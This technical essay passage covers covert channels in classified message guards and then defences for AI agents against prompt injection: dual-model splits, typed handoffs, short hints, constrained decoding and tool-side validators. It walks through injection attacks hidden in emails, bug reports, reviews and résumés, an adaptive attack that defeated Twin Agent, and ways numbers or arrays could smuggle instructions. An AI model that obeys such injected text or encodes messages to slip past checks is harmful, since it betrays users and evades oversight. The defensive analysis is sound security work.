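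Random delays, which Fiducia's example also uses, slow messages less but weaken the signal without removing it. Proctor and Neumann (1992), in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, consider a channel that delivers one bit every thousand seconds, with a quarter of the bits wrong. A spy who wants the answer to a yes-or-no question has the program send the answer repeatedly and believes whichever one arrives more often. He can be 99 percent confident in that answer after around five hours.

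Omission is the hardest of the three to control. The program can send 10 bits per batch by reporting or leaving out each of the ten ships, and no format check can examine a report that never arrived. The guard would need an independent source, such as a second radar, to know which ships were there. Two sensors will sometimes disagree for innocent reasons, so the site has to tolerate some gaps. If it allows one missing ship in ten, the program can leave out any one of them or none, and those 11 choices still let it send about 3.5 bits per batch.

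An independent source can also supply values, so that the sender cannot choose them. Lampson proposed this and called it "masking". In his scheme, the customer calculates the bill from published prices, and the program can only accept it or reject the job. A guard could similarly assign its own track numbers. But if it got every ship's position from a second radar, it would hardly need the sender's reports, and the site would have to trust the second radar instead.

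Headers and optional fields are easier to deal with. Isode advises stripping unneeded headers because they could serve as a covert channel. One candidate for removal is the header that identifies the message being replied to. Removing it makes a conversation harder to follow, but the text can still get through.

### Rate limits and short secrets

A guard can also limit how often a sender makes the choices that valid messages still allow. The US Naval Research Laboratory specified such a limit for a device that encrypts messages before they enter an untrusted network. The headers bypass the encryption because the network needs to read them to route the messages. In *The ECA Critical Requirements Model*, Payne, Mihelcic and colleagues (1992) require the device to check the length and range of every header field, but acknowledge that these checks "do not ensure perfect confidentiality". They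 therefore also cap the header data it lets past at a starting allowance plus a fixed rate multiplied by the time elapsed. The device must send each message once and in order of arrival, which keeps malicious code inside it from signaling by reordering or repeating messages, but does not stop a sender from choosing the original order.

A cap delays legitimate messages as much as malicious ones, so the site has to decide how low to set it. US evaluation criteria from the 1980s gave two thresholds for computers that handle several classification levels. As Gligor summarizes the guidance, developers should eliminate channels faster than 0.1 bits per second where they can, slow any they can't eliminate to 1 bit per second or less, and make any that still exceed 0.1 auditable. They can ignore channels slower than 0.1.

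If the site sends one contact report a minute, the last two digits of the coordinates can carry about 0.22 bits per second. By these criteria, the site could leave the channel open and audit it, although the whole key would leak in 20 minutes. Rounding to the nearest tenth lowers the rate to 0.03 bits per second, which is low enough to ignore under the guidance, but the key would still leak in a little over two hours.

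Gligor criticizes the thresholds for this reason and argues that the limit should depend on the secret. In one of the guide's examples, a computer holds 10,000 satellite images and has a channel of 10,000 bits per second. A spy could extract about 18 images an hour, less than 0.2 percent of the collection, and Gligor calls this negligible. In another example, the computer holds 64-bit keys that stay in use for eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second would leak a key in under 11 minutes, so Gligor suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second.

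Auditing doesn't solve the problem either, because the program can encrypt what it leaks. An auditor who suspects the digits hide a message can't read it or even tell it from noise.

A rate can also mislead because it is a long-run average. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, define the capacity of a noiseless channel as the limit, as t grows, of log₂ N(t) / t, where N(t) is the number of different messages that the sender could complete in time t. They describe a channel whose first bit takes one unit of time, the second two, the third four, and so on. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 units, so the average rate is n / (2ⁿ − 1), which approaches zero as n grows, and the capacity is therefore zero. Yet the sender can deliver 4 bits without error in 15 units. For short secrets, Moskowitz and Kang therefore also consider the length of the message that can get through and how accurately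 it arrives.

The starting allowance in a rate limit creates the same problem. A guard might let 20 contact reports through at once and then one a minute. The allowance doesn't change the long-run rate, but it lets the program send the whole key in the first burst. For a secret of known length, it is more useful to calculate how many messages the program needs and whether it can send them before the secret expires.

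### Who has to worry

Covert channels matter only if somebody is prepared to use them. Proctor and Neumann accept that an installation can tolerate them if it has no malicious users or no Trojan horses. A Trojan horse is a program that secretly does something besides its apparent job, and an honest officer can install one without knowing it. Proctor and Neumann doubt that many sites can be sure of either condition, since reviewing every program and update is expensive.

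A spy with a clearance has less use for a covert channel, because he can memorize the secret or copy it by hand. A Trojan horse on the high side needs one if the guard is its only way out. The channel's capacity is therefore most useful for judging a site whose operators distrust the software that produces its reports. An assessor who trusts the software but not all of the staff would probably do better to look at doors, telephones and USB sticks first.

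Proctor and Neumann also reject the idea that a slow channel is usually safe, because one yes-or-no answer may be the whole secret. They make an exception for tactical data that loses its classification before it could leak out. They want designers to eliminate covert channels by giving each classification level its own processors. This would keep a program from signaling through the load on a shared computer, but a sender could still encode information in the choices it makes within a message that a guard is supposed to pass.

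The number of bits is a poor measure of what a careless sender might reveal. Suppose the contact report had one more field, recording whether the sighting came from an intercepted phone call. It would add one bit to the 82 in the closed fields, and a malicious program would gain almost nothing from it. But an officer who truthfully entered "yes" would tell the ally that somebody was listening to the captain. The 35.9 bits in the latitude and longitude, by contrast, reveal nothing important if the guidance allows the ally to know where the ship is. To prevent careless leaks, a reviewer has to ask what each permitted value would reveal if it were true, whether the field has two possible values or 360,000.

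## Turning untrusted text into typed values before an AI agent acts

To resist prompt injection, an AI agent needs a limit on what it reads, much as a strict guard limits messages to closed fields. Such a guard would refuse prose from strangers, but an agent reads a lot of it. Instead of refusing the prose, a developer can have one language model read it and fill in a form, and give the power to act to a second model that reads only the completed form.

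### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant between two models. A quarantined model reads untrusted data and has no tools. A privileged model takes requests from the user and can use tools, for example to send email, but never receives the raw untrusted data. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, runs the tools and moves data between the models.

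If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the system works as follows:

1. The privileged model requests the latest email. The controller fetches it and stores the text under the name VAR1.
2. The privileged model requests a summary of VAR1. The controller passes the text to the quarantined model.
3. The quarantined model writes the summary. The controller stores it as VAR2 and tells the privileged model only that the summary is ready.
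4. The privileged model instructs the controller to show VAR2 to the user.

An instruction hidden in the email may spoil the summary, but the model that reads it can't send or delete anything. The privileged model handles only the names of two opaque variables, VAR1 and VAR2, whose contents it can pass on but not read.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and worse to use, and one programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection. A summary of a hostile email could also persuade the user to paste private data into a website. He didn't expect approval prompts to help much either, since users learn to click OK as fast as they can.

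An opaque variable can also do harm even if the privileged model never reads it. Suppose the quarantined model extracts an address from an email, and the privileged model sends a file there. A hidden instruction in the email could make the quarantined model supply the attacker's address instead. CaMeL, a later system from Google DeepMind, adds rules on where such values may go.

### Six patterns and their common limit

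*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) lists the dual-model split as one of six ways to build a safer agent. All six follow the principle that untrusted input, once an agent has read it, must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still change |
|---|---|---|
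| Action selector | The model picks from a list of prepared actions and never sees their results | Which prepared action runs, if the request itself is hostile |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads any outside data | The arguments of those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted value | The value for that document |
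| Dual model | The privileged model handles outside text only through opaque variables | The text inside the variables |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the outside data | The data that the program passes along |
| Context minimization | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Whatever the system kept from the request, such as a database query |

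These patterns work best when the user's request determines what the agent should do. "Send today's schedule to my boss" requires the same two tool calls whatever the schedule contains. But an agent fixing a reported bug needs the details of the bug to plan its work, and an agent arranging a meeting needs the other person's availability. Opaque variables don't help in these cases because the privileged model can't base a decision on content it never receives.

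Willison allowed one exception, for when the quarantined model sorts a text into one of several fixed categories, because the controller can check that the output is exactly one of them before passing it on. Map-reduce works similarly. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, an agent finds this month's invoices and emails them to the accounting department. A separate model reads each file and returns only yes or no. A malicious file can be wrongly counted as an invoice, but it can't change the answer for any other file or the address the email goes to.

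### Four types that may cross

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) turns this exception into a general method. The quarantined model may send the privileged model integers, floating-point numbers (numbers with a fractional part), true-or-false values, and choices from a list the developer has reviewed. It may combine these values in an object or a short array, and it may set opaque variables, but no free text may reach the privileged model.

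Jacob and colleagues reason that an instruction needs free text, which a number or a true-or-false value can't hold, and that a choice from a fixed list contains only words the developer wrote. They use "handoff" to mean the set of values that the quarantined model passes on. Most model providers offer a feature that forces the model's output to fit the handoff's schema. The quarantined model can read anything because it can affect the rest of the system only through the handoff.

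An examiner can read the schema and confirm that it has no field for a sentence, just as they can when a site replaces the contact report's remarks with a field for the arrival day. This holds for any language model and any attack text, because it doesn't depend on anyone recognizing an attack.

### The bug fixer's handoff

The most elaborate of the three agents that Jacob and colleagues built repairs software. It starts from a bug report that anyone on the internet could have written. The quarantined model reads the report, explores a copy of the code, and fills in these fields:

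| Field | Type | Permitted values |
|---|---|---|
| Bug category | Listed choice | 52 kinds of bug, such as "race condition" or "off-by-one bug" |
| Scope of the fix | Listed choice | Small and local, several places, or complex |
| Code regions | Array | One entry for each suspicious piece of code |
| File, in each region | Integer | The file's position in a sorted list of all files |
| Role, in each region | Listed choice | 8 roles, such as code suspected to contain the bug |
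| First and last line, in each region | Two integers | Line numbers |

Files appear as numbers because a file name is text, and an attacker might get the quarantined model to invent a name. The system lists the real files before the run and converts each number back into a path afterwards.

Suppose a user reports that a function returns 0 for an empty list but should return nothing, because other programs treat 0 as a measurement. The handoff might look like this:

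```json
{"bug_category": "missing or incorrect return value",
 "fix_scope": "small localized fix",
 "code_regions": [
   {"file_index": 212, "role": "region suspected to contain the bug",
    "start_line": 40, "end_line": 52}]}
```

The agent now has a place to look, but no information about whether the function should return nothing, report an error or do something else. Jacob and colleagues recover part of this information with two more steps. A planner model, which sees only the handoff and a clean copy of the code, writes three repair plans. A quarantined judge, which can read the original report, compares the plans and returns the number of the best one. If one plan is to return nothing, the judge can choose it, and the user's wish then reaches the agent as one of three numbers. If none of the plans fits, the judge cannot explain what is missing.

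The privileged agent receives the handoff and the winning plan, then repairs a fresh copy of the code. An attacker who controls the judge can make it pick the worst plan but can't add text to any plan.

### Three experiments

Jacob and colleagues compared each protected agent with an ordinary one that reads the untrusted text directly. They measured how often each agent completed its task when there was no attack, and how often an attack worked.

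| Agent | Tasks | Model | Tasks completed, ordinary → protected | Attacks that worked, ordinary → protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 500 purchases | GPT-4o | 21.8% → 22.4% | 31.7% → 0% |
| Calendar | 100 pairs of people | GPT-4o | 90% → 91% | 63% → 0% |
| Bug fixing | 180 bugs | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% → 45.0% | 98.9% → 0% |

The tests used only one attack text per agent. That would be weak evidence for a filter that tries to recognize attacks, but the argument for this design's security depends on what data can get through, and the tests mainly confirm that the team built what it designed.

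The shopping agent worked in WebShop, a simulated store with about 1.2 million products. Each user asked for a product with certain attributes at a certain price. The quarantined model gave every customer review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supported the product and one for its relevance. The privileged model received the median of each score and the number of reviews. The team added an attack to one review of the right product to steer the agent away from it. Because the agent's choices varied, the team ran each purchase five times and counted a success if the agent got it fully right in three.

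This test probably doesn't show what the agent loses by not reading reviews. WebShop has no reviews of its own, so the team generated some with GPT-4o. WebShop grades a purchase by whether it matches the requested attributes and price, so an agent that ignored the reviews might have done just as well. The privileged model still reads the rest of the product page as text. On a site where outside sellers write the descriptions, a seller could hide an instruction there, and the two scores would not stop it.

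For the calendar test, a language model invented a week of appointments for each of 200 people, and the team paired them at random. In each pair, one person's agent had to arrange a meeting by email with the other's agent. The quarantined model converted the incoming emails into a list of one-hour slots and put any description of the meeting into an opaque variable. In the attack, the other agent asked for the user's calendar data. The ordinary agent leaked private details in 63 of the 100 email threads, and the protected agent leaked them in none.

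The opaque description creates a risk that this test would not reveal. The agent adds the description to the user's calendar, which the privileged model can read, so the agent may read a stranger's text when it arranges its next meeting. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest addressing this in a similar booking agent by letting it look up free times without seeing event descriptions.

The bugs came from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of 300 real software issues with tests for the correct fix. The team kept 180 after removing feature requests, bugs set aside for development and three bugs that caused errors. The attack was an instruction to create an unrelated file, and the ordinary agent followed it for 178 of the 180 bugs. Without an attack, the ordinary agent fixed 123 bugs and the protected agent fixed 81.

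Jacob and colleagues attribute the loss to how much natural-language context matters in bug reports. A scheduling agent needs little from an email except the times, which fit into closed fields. A bug report also contains the behavior the user expected, the error message and perhaps a guess at the cause, and the handoff has no field for much of this. The developer may not know in advance which detail will matter. Even this schema took considerable testing on the development bugs, so another application might well start with a worse one.

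The model that fixed 45.0 percent of the benchmark with protection fixes 68.3 percent without it, so someone choosing an agent today would have to decide whether the security is worth losing about a third of the fixes. The team calls 45.0 percent substantial and notes that an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, fixed 48.0 percent without protection.

### How much a number can carry

An integer can contain an instruction if it is large enough. With two digits for each letter, from 01 for A to 26 for Z, a 100-digit number can spell out 50 letters. It can carry 332 bits, slightly more than the 60-character remarks field of the contact report. The privileged model would have to decode the number and then obey it, which may be unlikely. But typed values are attractive because they make such predictions about a model's behavior unnecessary.

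The developer can close the gap by giving every value a range:

| Type | What the developer should add |
|---|---|
| Integer | A minimum and a maximum |
| Floating-point number | A range and a fixed number of decimal places |
| True or false | Nothing |
| Listed choice | A list short enough to review |
| Array | A maximum length |

The shopping agent's two scores allow 11 × 11 = 121 combinations, or 6.9 bits per review. Taking the median further reduces a single review's influence. If five reviews have support scores of 3, 7, 8, 9 and 9, the median is 8. If an attacker changes one of the 9s to 0, the median drops only to 7. An attacker who writes more than half of the reviews can set the median to any score.

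Arrays need a length limit because many small values can together encode a sentence. The test calendar has nine one-hour slots a day, or 63 a week, so each slot in the list carries about 6 bits and a list of 50 carries about 299. Jacob and colleagues therefore call for a small upper bound, but they don't state it, and they describe the quarantined model as choosing the length in both the calendar and the bug-fixing agent. A controller could also sort the slots and remove duplicates, so that the list shows only which of the 63 slots are in it and carries at most 63 bits.

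The bug fixer's handoff can carry much more information. If a project has 5,000 files of up to 2,000 lines each, a region can carry about 36 bits, and a handoff with five regions about 188. Most of these bits select existing code, so an attacker would find it harder to spell out an order with them than with freely chosen digits. But they can direct the agent to any text already in the project, including a comment where an attacker has planted an instruction.

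A developer can also restrict the handoff to a single word. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes software for running agents in which a program gives an untrusted page to a fresh model with no access to the project or the network. The program asks one question, such as whether a bug report concerns the parser, and accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear". It records any other reply, and any failure or timeout, as "unclear". Each call gives the page at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, of influence over the agent, as long as timing and failures reveal nothing more. Ten questions about the same page could give it up to about 16 bits. Eisenach and colleagues also warn that the method does not protect an agent that fetches and reads the page anyway.

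### Valid values that are false

Even 1.6 bits can cause harm if a "yes" makes the agent pay a bill. Jacob and colleagues concede that their method doesn't prevent misinformation, and Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge the same limit. An attacker who can't give the privileged model orders can still get the quarantined model to fill in false values, which will pass the schema just as a false contact report would pass a format check.

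This could be serious in the bug fixer, where a hostile report might lead the quarantined model to select the lines that check passwords and label them "incorrect conditional logic or predicate". The privileged agent might find that the code is correct and leave it alone, or it might "repair" the check and weaken it. The experiment doesn't show which is more likely, because the team excluded misleading inputs from its threat model and counted an attack as successful only if the unrelated file appeared. The team also measured usefulness only in the absence of attacks.

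Beurer-Kellner and colleagues partly answer this worry by comparing the injection with an ordinary lie. An attacker who tricks a model into labeling a file as an invoice achieves no more than they would with a convincing fake invoice, and a job applicant can exaggerate with or without hidden instructions. This standard is useful because a system that limits attackers to ordinary lying has removed the new danger that language models brought.

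Hidden instructions can still make a lie harder to detect. A résumé might truthfully list two years of experience but also contain white-on-white text that makes the quarantined model report 20 years. A recruiter who opened the résumé would see nothing false in it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having the system show which passages support each value, so the recruiter can check the number against the résumé.

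Converting a report to typed values also removes evidence that might expose a lie. An engineer who reads a bug report may notice that the error message doesn't match the software version, or that the writer seems oddly interested in the password check. The privileged agent sees only a category and some line numbers, so it needs other evidence, such as a test that fails before the repair and passes afterwards. A developer could also require a person to approve any change to security code, such as the password check, whatever the handoff contains.

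### When developers let text cross

OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* advises developers to use listed choices, fixed schemas and required field names between an agent's steps to eliminate the free-form channels that attackers exploit. A listed choice eliminates free-form text, but structured output with required field names may still contain a text field of any length.

Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, tested such a schema in an email assistant. One agent read the emails and wrote a JSON summary with fields for the sender, subject, contents and action items, and a second agent, which could send email, read only the summary. The team started with 22,899 attack emails from an earlier competition and kept the 649 that worked against a single agent based on GPT-5 mini. The same 649 attacks then gave these results:

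| Setup | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|
| One agent, with JSON summaries | 92 (14.2%) |
| Two agents, with plain-text summaries | 2 (0.3%) |
| Two agents, with JSON summaries | 0 |

Most of the protection therefore came from separating the reader from the email tool. In the last setup, material from the attacks still appeared in 63.7 percent of the summaries, but it never led the second agent to send a forbidden email. Closed fields would have kept all of the attackers' wording from reaching that agent, whereas with text fields the result depends on how the agent reacts to what it reads. Cheng and Tsao did not test attacks written to survive summarizing.

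*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) deliberately lets text reach the agent that acts, but keeps it short. An Explore Agent reads the untrusted material and follows the progress of a Safe Agent, which can act. At each step, the Explore Agent can send the Safe Agent a hint of up to 100 characters, or 200 in one of the tests. Since the Explore Agent already knows what the Safe Agent has seen, the hint only has to supply what is missing for the next step. For the function that returns 0, the hint could be "should return nothing for an empty list".

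The design relies on the observation that successful attacks on the newest models tend to be long. Hu and colleagues also use a language model to screen each hint for attacks, and they instruct the Safe Agent to treat hints as background information, not orders.

Both groups tested bug fixing with GPT-5.2 on bugs from SWE-bench Lite, although they selected different ones:

| What the acting agent receives | Bugs fixed | Attacks that worked |
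|---|---|---|
| The whole report (Jacob and colleagues, 180 bugs) | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| Typed values | 45.0% | 0% |
| The whole report (Hu and colleagues, 232 bugs) | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| Nothing from the report | 0% | 0% |
| Hints of up to 100 characters | 62.5% | 0% |

On AgentDojo, a set of office, travel and banking tasks, the hints cut the success rate of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 41.5 to 0.1 percent, and the share of tasks completed rose from 61.9 to 62.9 percent overall. But on tasks in the messaging program Slack, completion fell from 90.5 to 66.7 percent. On 60 customer-management and finance tasks from a third benchmark, 3.3 percent of attacks still worked.

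The team also built an attack specifically to defeat Twin Agent, which the earlier attacks were not designed to do. An automated attacker refined short hostile hints over 100 rounds, and an instruction in the bug report told the Explore Agent to copy such a hint. In a separate test of this step, the Explore Agent copied the hint every time, so the attacker effectively controlled that agent. In full runs, hostile hints got past the screening model for 57 of the 232 bugs, and the Safe Agent carried out the harmful action for 11, or 4.7 percent of all 232.

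Hu and colleagues regard these failures as random because none recurred when they ran the 11 cases five more times each. But if each attempt had an independent 4.7 percent chance of succeeding, an attacker who filed 50 hostile reports would have about a 91 percent chance of succeeding at least once. At that rate, there would still be about a 7 percent chance of seeing no successes in 55 reruns, so the reruns suggest that the true rate is lower but don't prove it.

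Twin Agent costs about twice as much to run as the ordinary agent and comes with no formal guarantee. A hint of 100 printable characters can carry about 657 bits, more than the contact report with its remarks, and the Explore Agent can send a new hint at every step. Longer hints helped the agent fix more bugs but also let more attacks through. An examiner can't approve every possible hint in advance, so they have to judge the design by its measured attack rates, which may change with the next model or a better attacker.

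Some developers let the acting model read everything, then check its decisions. Google describes such a check in Chrome, where the Gemini model that plans each action reads the web page, and a separate model, partly inspired by Willison's split, checks the planner's output. This keeps the context that typed values discard, but the protection again depends on a language model's judgment.

A scheduling agent has little reason to accept that risk, because the times it needs fit into closed fields. Hints make more sense for a bug-fixing agent whose patches an engineer reviews before anyone uses them. That agent should work in an isolated copy of the project, because a harmful command can do damage before the engineer sees the patch.

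## Forcing a model's output to fit a tool schema

Typed values protect an agent only if the quarantined model's output fits the schema, and a tool call's arguments must fit the tool's schema too. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and it may well write "two" where a tool needs the number 2. A developer can enforce the schema by validating the finished output, then rejecting it or asking the model to try again if it fails. The other way is constrained decoding, which at each step blocks every token that would break the schema.

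Rejecting output that doesn't match the schema and trying again works with any model, but it can take many tries. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, developers before 2024 often repeated a request until the output matched. In OpenAI's tests with complex schemas, an older model, gpt-4-0613, matched the schema less than 40 percent of the time. Even if each try had an independent 40 percent chance of matching, a program that gave up after three tries would fail on about 22 percent of requests.

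### Constrained decoding with six tokens

Suppose an agent buys ink cartridges with a tool that has two fields, one for express delivery and one for the quantity:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "express":  {"type": "boolean"},
    "quantity": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 20}
  },
  "required": ["express", "quantity"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The decoder first turns the schema into a grammar, which is a set of rules for writing out a valid call:

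```
CALL    =  {"express":FLAG,"quantity":NUMBER}
FLAG    =  true | false
NUMBER  =  1 | 2 | 3 | ... | 20
```

A parser then follows the grammar as the model generates text. Its state records the current position in the grammar and what may come next, and the decoder checks the model's vocabulary against this state. In this example, the vocabulary has only six tokens: `{"express":`, `true`, `false`, `,"quantity":`, `1` and `}`.

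| Text so far | What the parser expects | Permitted tokens |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | The start of the call | `{"express":` |
| `{"express":` | A flag | `true`, `false` |
| `{"express":true` | The second field's name | `,"quantity":` |
| `{"express":true,"quantity":` | A first digit | `1` |
| `{"express":true,"quantity":1` | A second digit or the end | `1`, `}` |
| `{"express":true,"quantity":11` | The end | `}` |

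With this vocabulary, the model can order 1 cartridge or 11. After 11, the decoder blocks another 1 because 111 is above the maximum. A real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens. One of them ends the output, and the decoder would permit it only after the closing brace.

The model still chooses among the permitted tokens. At each step it gives every token a probability, then the decoder sets the probabilities of blocked tokens to zero and divides the rest by their sum. If the model gives `true` 30 percent, `false` 10 percent and the other four tokens a total of 60 percent, the decoder raises `true` to 75 percent and `false` to 25 percent. An instruction hidden in a web page can change the model's probabilities, but it can't unblock a token, because the grammar comes from the schema, not from anything the model reads.

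### What the providers guarantee

OpenAI's *Structured outputs* promises that the output will always follow the developer's schema, with no missing fields and no values outside a permitted list. With the strict setting in Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, the model always names a tool it was offered, and the arguments follow that tool's schema. Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* also describes adherence to the schema as guaranteed. The settings in Google Cloud's *Enum FunctionCallingConfig.Types.Mode* let a developer force a tool call, forbid one, or limit the model to named functions.

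OpenAI reported that its first model with this feature scored 100 percent on tests where the older model scored below 40 percent. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of constrained decoding, because OpenAI had also trained the newer model to understand complicated schemas. The score also measures only whether the output matched the schema, not whether its values were correct.

Each guarantee covers only part of JSON Schema. The table below compares the features that the contact report and the bug fixer's handoff need, as listed by OpenAI, Anthropic (*Structured outputs*) and Google (*Structured output*).

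| Feature | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types, listed values, required fields | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Range of a number | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pattern for a string | Yes | Simple patterns | Not listed |
| Maximum length of a string | Not listed | No | Not listed |
| Maximum length of an array | Yes | No | Yes |
| Conditions (if, then) | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

OpenAI models that customers have fine-tuned on their own data also lack support for ranges, patterns and array limits. No provider's list of supported features covers everything in the contact report's schema, and none of the three covers the rule that a stationary ship has a course of 0. A developer can sometimes replace a range with a list of allowed values. One of Anthropic's examples lists the numbers 1 to 10 for airline passengers, and the 20 cartridge quantities could be listed the same way.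 Listing all 180,001 latitudes would be impractical, and OpenAI allows only 1,000 listed values in a whole schema.

If a developer sends a schema with an unsupported feature directly to OpenAI or Anthropic, the service returns an error. Anthropic's helper libraries can rewrite the schema so that the service accepts it, and some of them then validate the response. An examiner therefore has to find out which schema the decoder received and what enforces any rules missing from it.

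Anthropic also accepts at most 20 strict tools per request, so an agent that offers the model 50 tools at once has to leave at least 30 unconstrained. Google warns that it may reject very large or deeply nested schemas, but gives no numbers. In a forum post, *Please document allowed schema complexity*, a developer complained that this made writing a schema a matter of trial and error, and said that OpenAI's models and Grok had handled the developer's schema without trouble.

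### When strict output still fails

A model may refuse a request for safety reasons and return the refusal instead of the structured output. OpenAI puts the refusal in a separate field. Anthropic gives the reason in the response but still returns the status code for success, so a program that checks only that code could mistake the refusal for a result.

The output can also stop early if it reaches a length limit. If that happens after `{"express":true,"quantity":1`, nobody can tell whether the model was about to order 1 cartridge or 11. Some programs repair broken JSON by adding the missing brace, which here would produce a valid order for 1. A program should discard truncated calls and ask again with a higher limit.

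The third exception Anthropic gives is that its decoder doesn't guarantee the capitalization of listed values, so a schema that permits "Conversation topic 3" may produce "Conversation Topic 3" without an error. This applies to strict tools as well, although *Strict tool use* advertises "No need to validate and retry tool calls". The tool's owner should match the output to the schema's listed values without regard to capitalization, then pass on the schema's spelling.

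Output that matches the schema can still be made up. OpenAI warns that a model may invent values when the input is unrelated to the schema, because it tries to fill in the fields anyway. The cartridge schema makes this more likely because it has no option for when the user never gave a quantity. Allowing "unknown" as a value, or adding a separate tool for asking the user, would give the model a truthful alternative.

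### Schemas in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard in which a server offers tools and a client program calls them for the model. Every tool has an input schema, and Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires servers to validate all inputs. A tool may also have an output schema, which the server's results must follow and which the client should check. These checks apply to finished messages, and the client's developer decides whether to use constrained decoding when the model writes its calls.

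Model Context Protocol (2025) already required clients and servers to support the 2020-12 edition of JSON Schema. Since July 2026, tool schemas may use any keyword from that edition, according to Model Context Protocol (2026). The Agentic AI Foundation, which looks after the standard, illustrates the benefit with a bank transfer. An internal transfer needs two account numbers, and a wire transfer needs international bank codes. The keyword oneOf accepts exactly one of these combinations, so a call can't mix them. However, none of the three model providers lists oneOf among its supported features, and Model Context Protocol warns that older clients may fail to validate the newer schemas. In practice, the server's validator may be the only thing that enforces the rule.

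Some of the standard's own sample schemas are loose. One for a weather tool allows unlisted fields, and another for a database tool doesn't restrict the query, so it would accept a command to delete a table.

The standard also makes it possible to check one copy of a message and deliver another. To support older clients, a server that returns structured data should also send the same data as text. If a client validates the structured copy but shows the model the text, a hostile server can put an instruction in the text and leave it out of the structured copy. The client should pass on only the copy it checked, as a security guard should. A similar problem arises when a network proxy checks an argument that the client has copied into a message header, but the server acts on the argument in the message body.

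When an input fails validation, the client should pass the server's error message to the model so that it can correct the call. Isode's guard, by contrast, gives no reason for a refusal. Retrying doesn't weaken the schema check, which refuses the same invalid call every time. But the model may choose a valid value that nobody asked for. In one of the standard's examples, a server rejects a departure date because it is in the past, and the error message includes today's date. If the model then picks a date next week, the call will be valid but may be for the wrong flight.

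### Whether constraints make answers worse

Blocking tokens can change which valid call the model writes. Suppose the model gives `true` a probability of 30 percent and `false` 10 percent after `{"express":`. It always continues correctly after `false`, but after `true` it gives the next permitted token only 10 percent, with the other 90 percent going to additions the schema doesn't allow. The rest of the call follows the schema in either case.

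When the model writes freely, 3 percent of its attempts are valid calls with `true` and 10 percent are valid calls with `false`. If the developer retries until a call is valid, about 77 percent of the accepted calls therefore choose ordinary delivery. Constrained decoding instead blocks the invalid tokens the model would often write after `true`, and 75 percent of the calls choose express. Both methods produce only valid calls, but they favor opposite answers. The gap disappears if the model would have written valid output without the constraint, which is one reason to train models on schemas, as OpenAI did.

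Researchers have disputed how much such effects matter on real tasks. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam and colleagues reported that format restrictions made models worse at reasoning. According to Castillo's *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini’s structured outputs*, the study compared structured and unstructured outputs on three reasoning tasks and six classification tasks. The commercial models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, all from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about models in use now. Castillo also notes that "structured output" can mean anything from a request for JSON in the prompt to constrained decoding. If the prompt only asks for JSON, blocked tokens can't explain a drop in accuracy.

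Part of the harm may come from making a model answer before it has worked through the problem. Current interfaces can avoid this. Anthropic applies the grammar only to the final output, so a model with thinking switched on can reason in free text first. Without such a feature, the order of the fields matters. OpenAI's decoder follows the order in the schema, and its mathematics example puts the steps before the final answer. Anthropic's decoder puts required fields before optional ones, so an optional explanation would come after a required answer, too late to improve it.

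Enforcing a schema on a small call like the cartridge order probably reduces accuracy only slightly if the model has already reasoned in free text. A developer can measure the loss by running the same tasks with and without enforcement and comparing how many orders are correct, rather than how many fit the schema.

### Where the check has to sit

The ordering agent might also have a tool for running code, on a machine that stores the password to the shop's ordering system. A hostile web page could cause the model to write a short script that orders 500 cartridges directly from the shop. The model would never call the ordering tool, so neither the decoder nor a validator in front of that tool would restrict the order, just as a guard can't restrict traffic that bypasses it over a maintenance cable.

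The owner therefore has to put the validator in a separate program on the only path to the shop. Only that program holds the password, and the agent can't change the program or read its memory. Having the model check its own calls is no substitute, because a page that causes it to place a bad order may also cause it to approve that order.

The validator can be very small:

```python
def check_order(call):
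    if type(call) is not dict or set(call) != {"express", "quantity"}:
        raise ValueError("wrong fields")
    if type(call["express"]) is not bool:
        raise ValueError("express must be true or false")
    if type(call["quantity"]) is not int or not 1 <= call["quantity"] <= 20:
        raise ValueError("quantity must be a whole number from 1 to 20")
    return {"express": call["express"], "quantity": call["quantity"]}
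```

A reviewer should test values on both sides of each limit, and also try a quantity of `true`. Python treats true as an integer equal to 1, so a common, looser type check would accept it, but this code compares exact types and rejects it. The function also returns a new call built from the checked values, as a guard builds a new message from the values it has checked. For more complex calls, the owner could generate the code with the verified tools that guard builders use.

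The owner can't inspect a provider's decoder in this way. It runs on the provider's computers, the provider can change it, and a programmer can lose its protection by deleting one setting or switching to another model. The owner would learn about the capitalization problem only from the documentation or failed calls. A validator directly in front of the tool checks every call it receives, whichever model or program wrote it.

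If the server belongs to another company, the agent's owner still needs a validator on its own side. The server's checks are there to protect the other company, which may be happy to accept an order for 500 cartridges.

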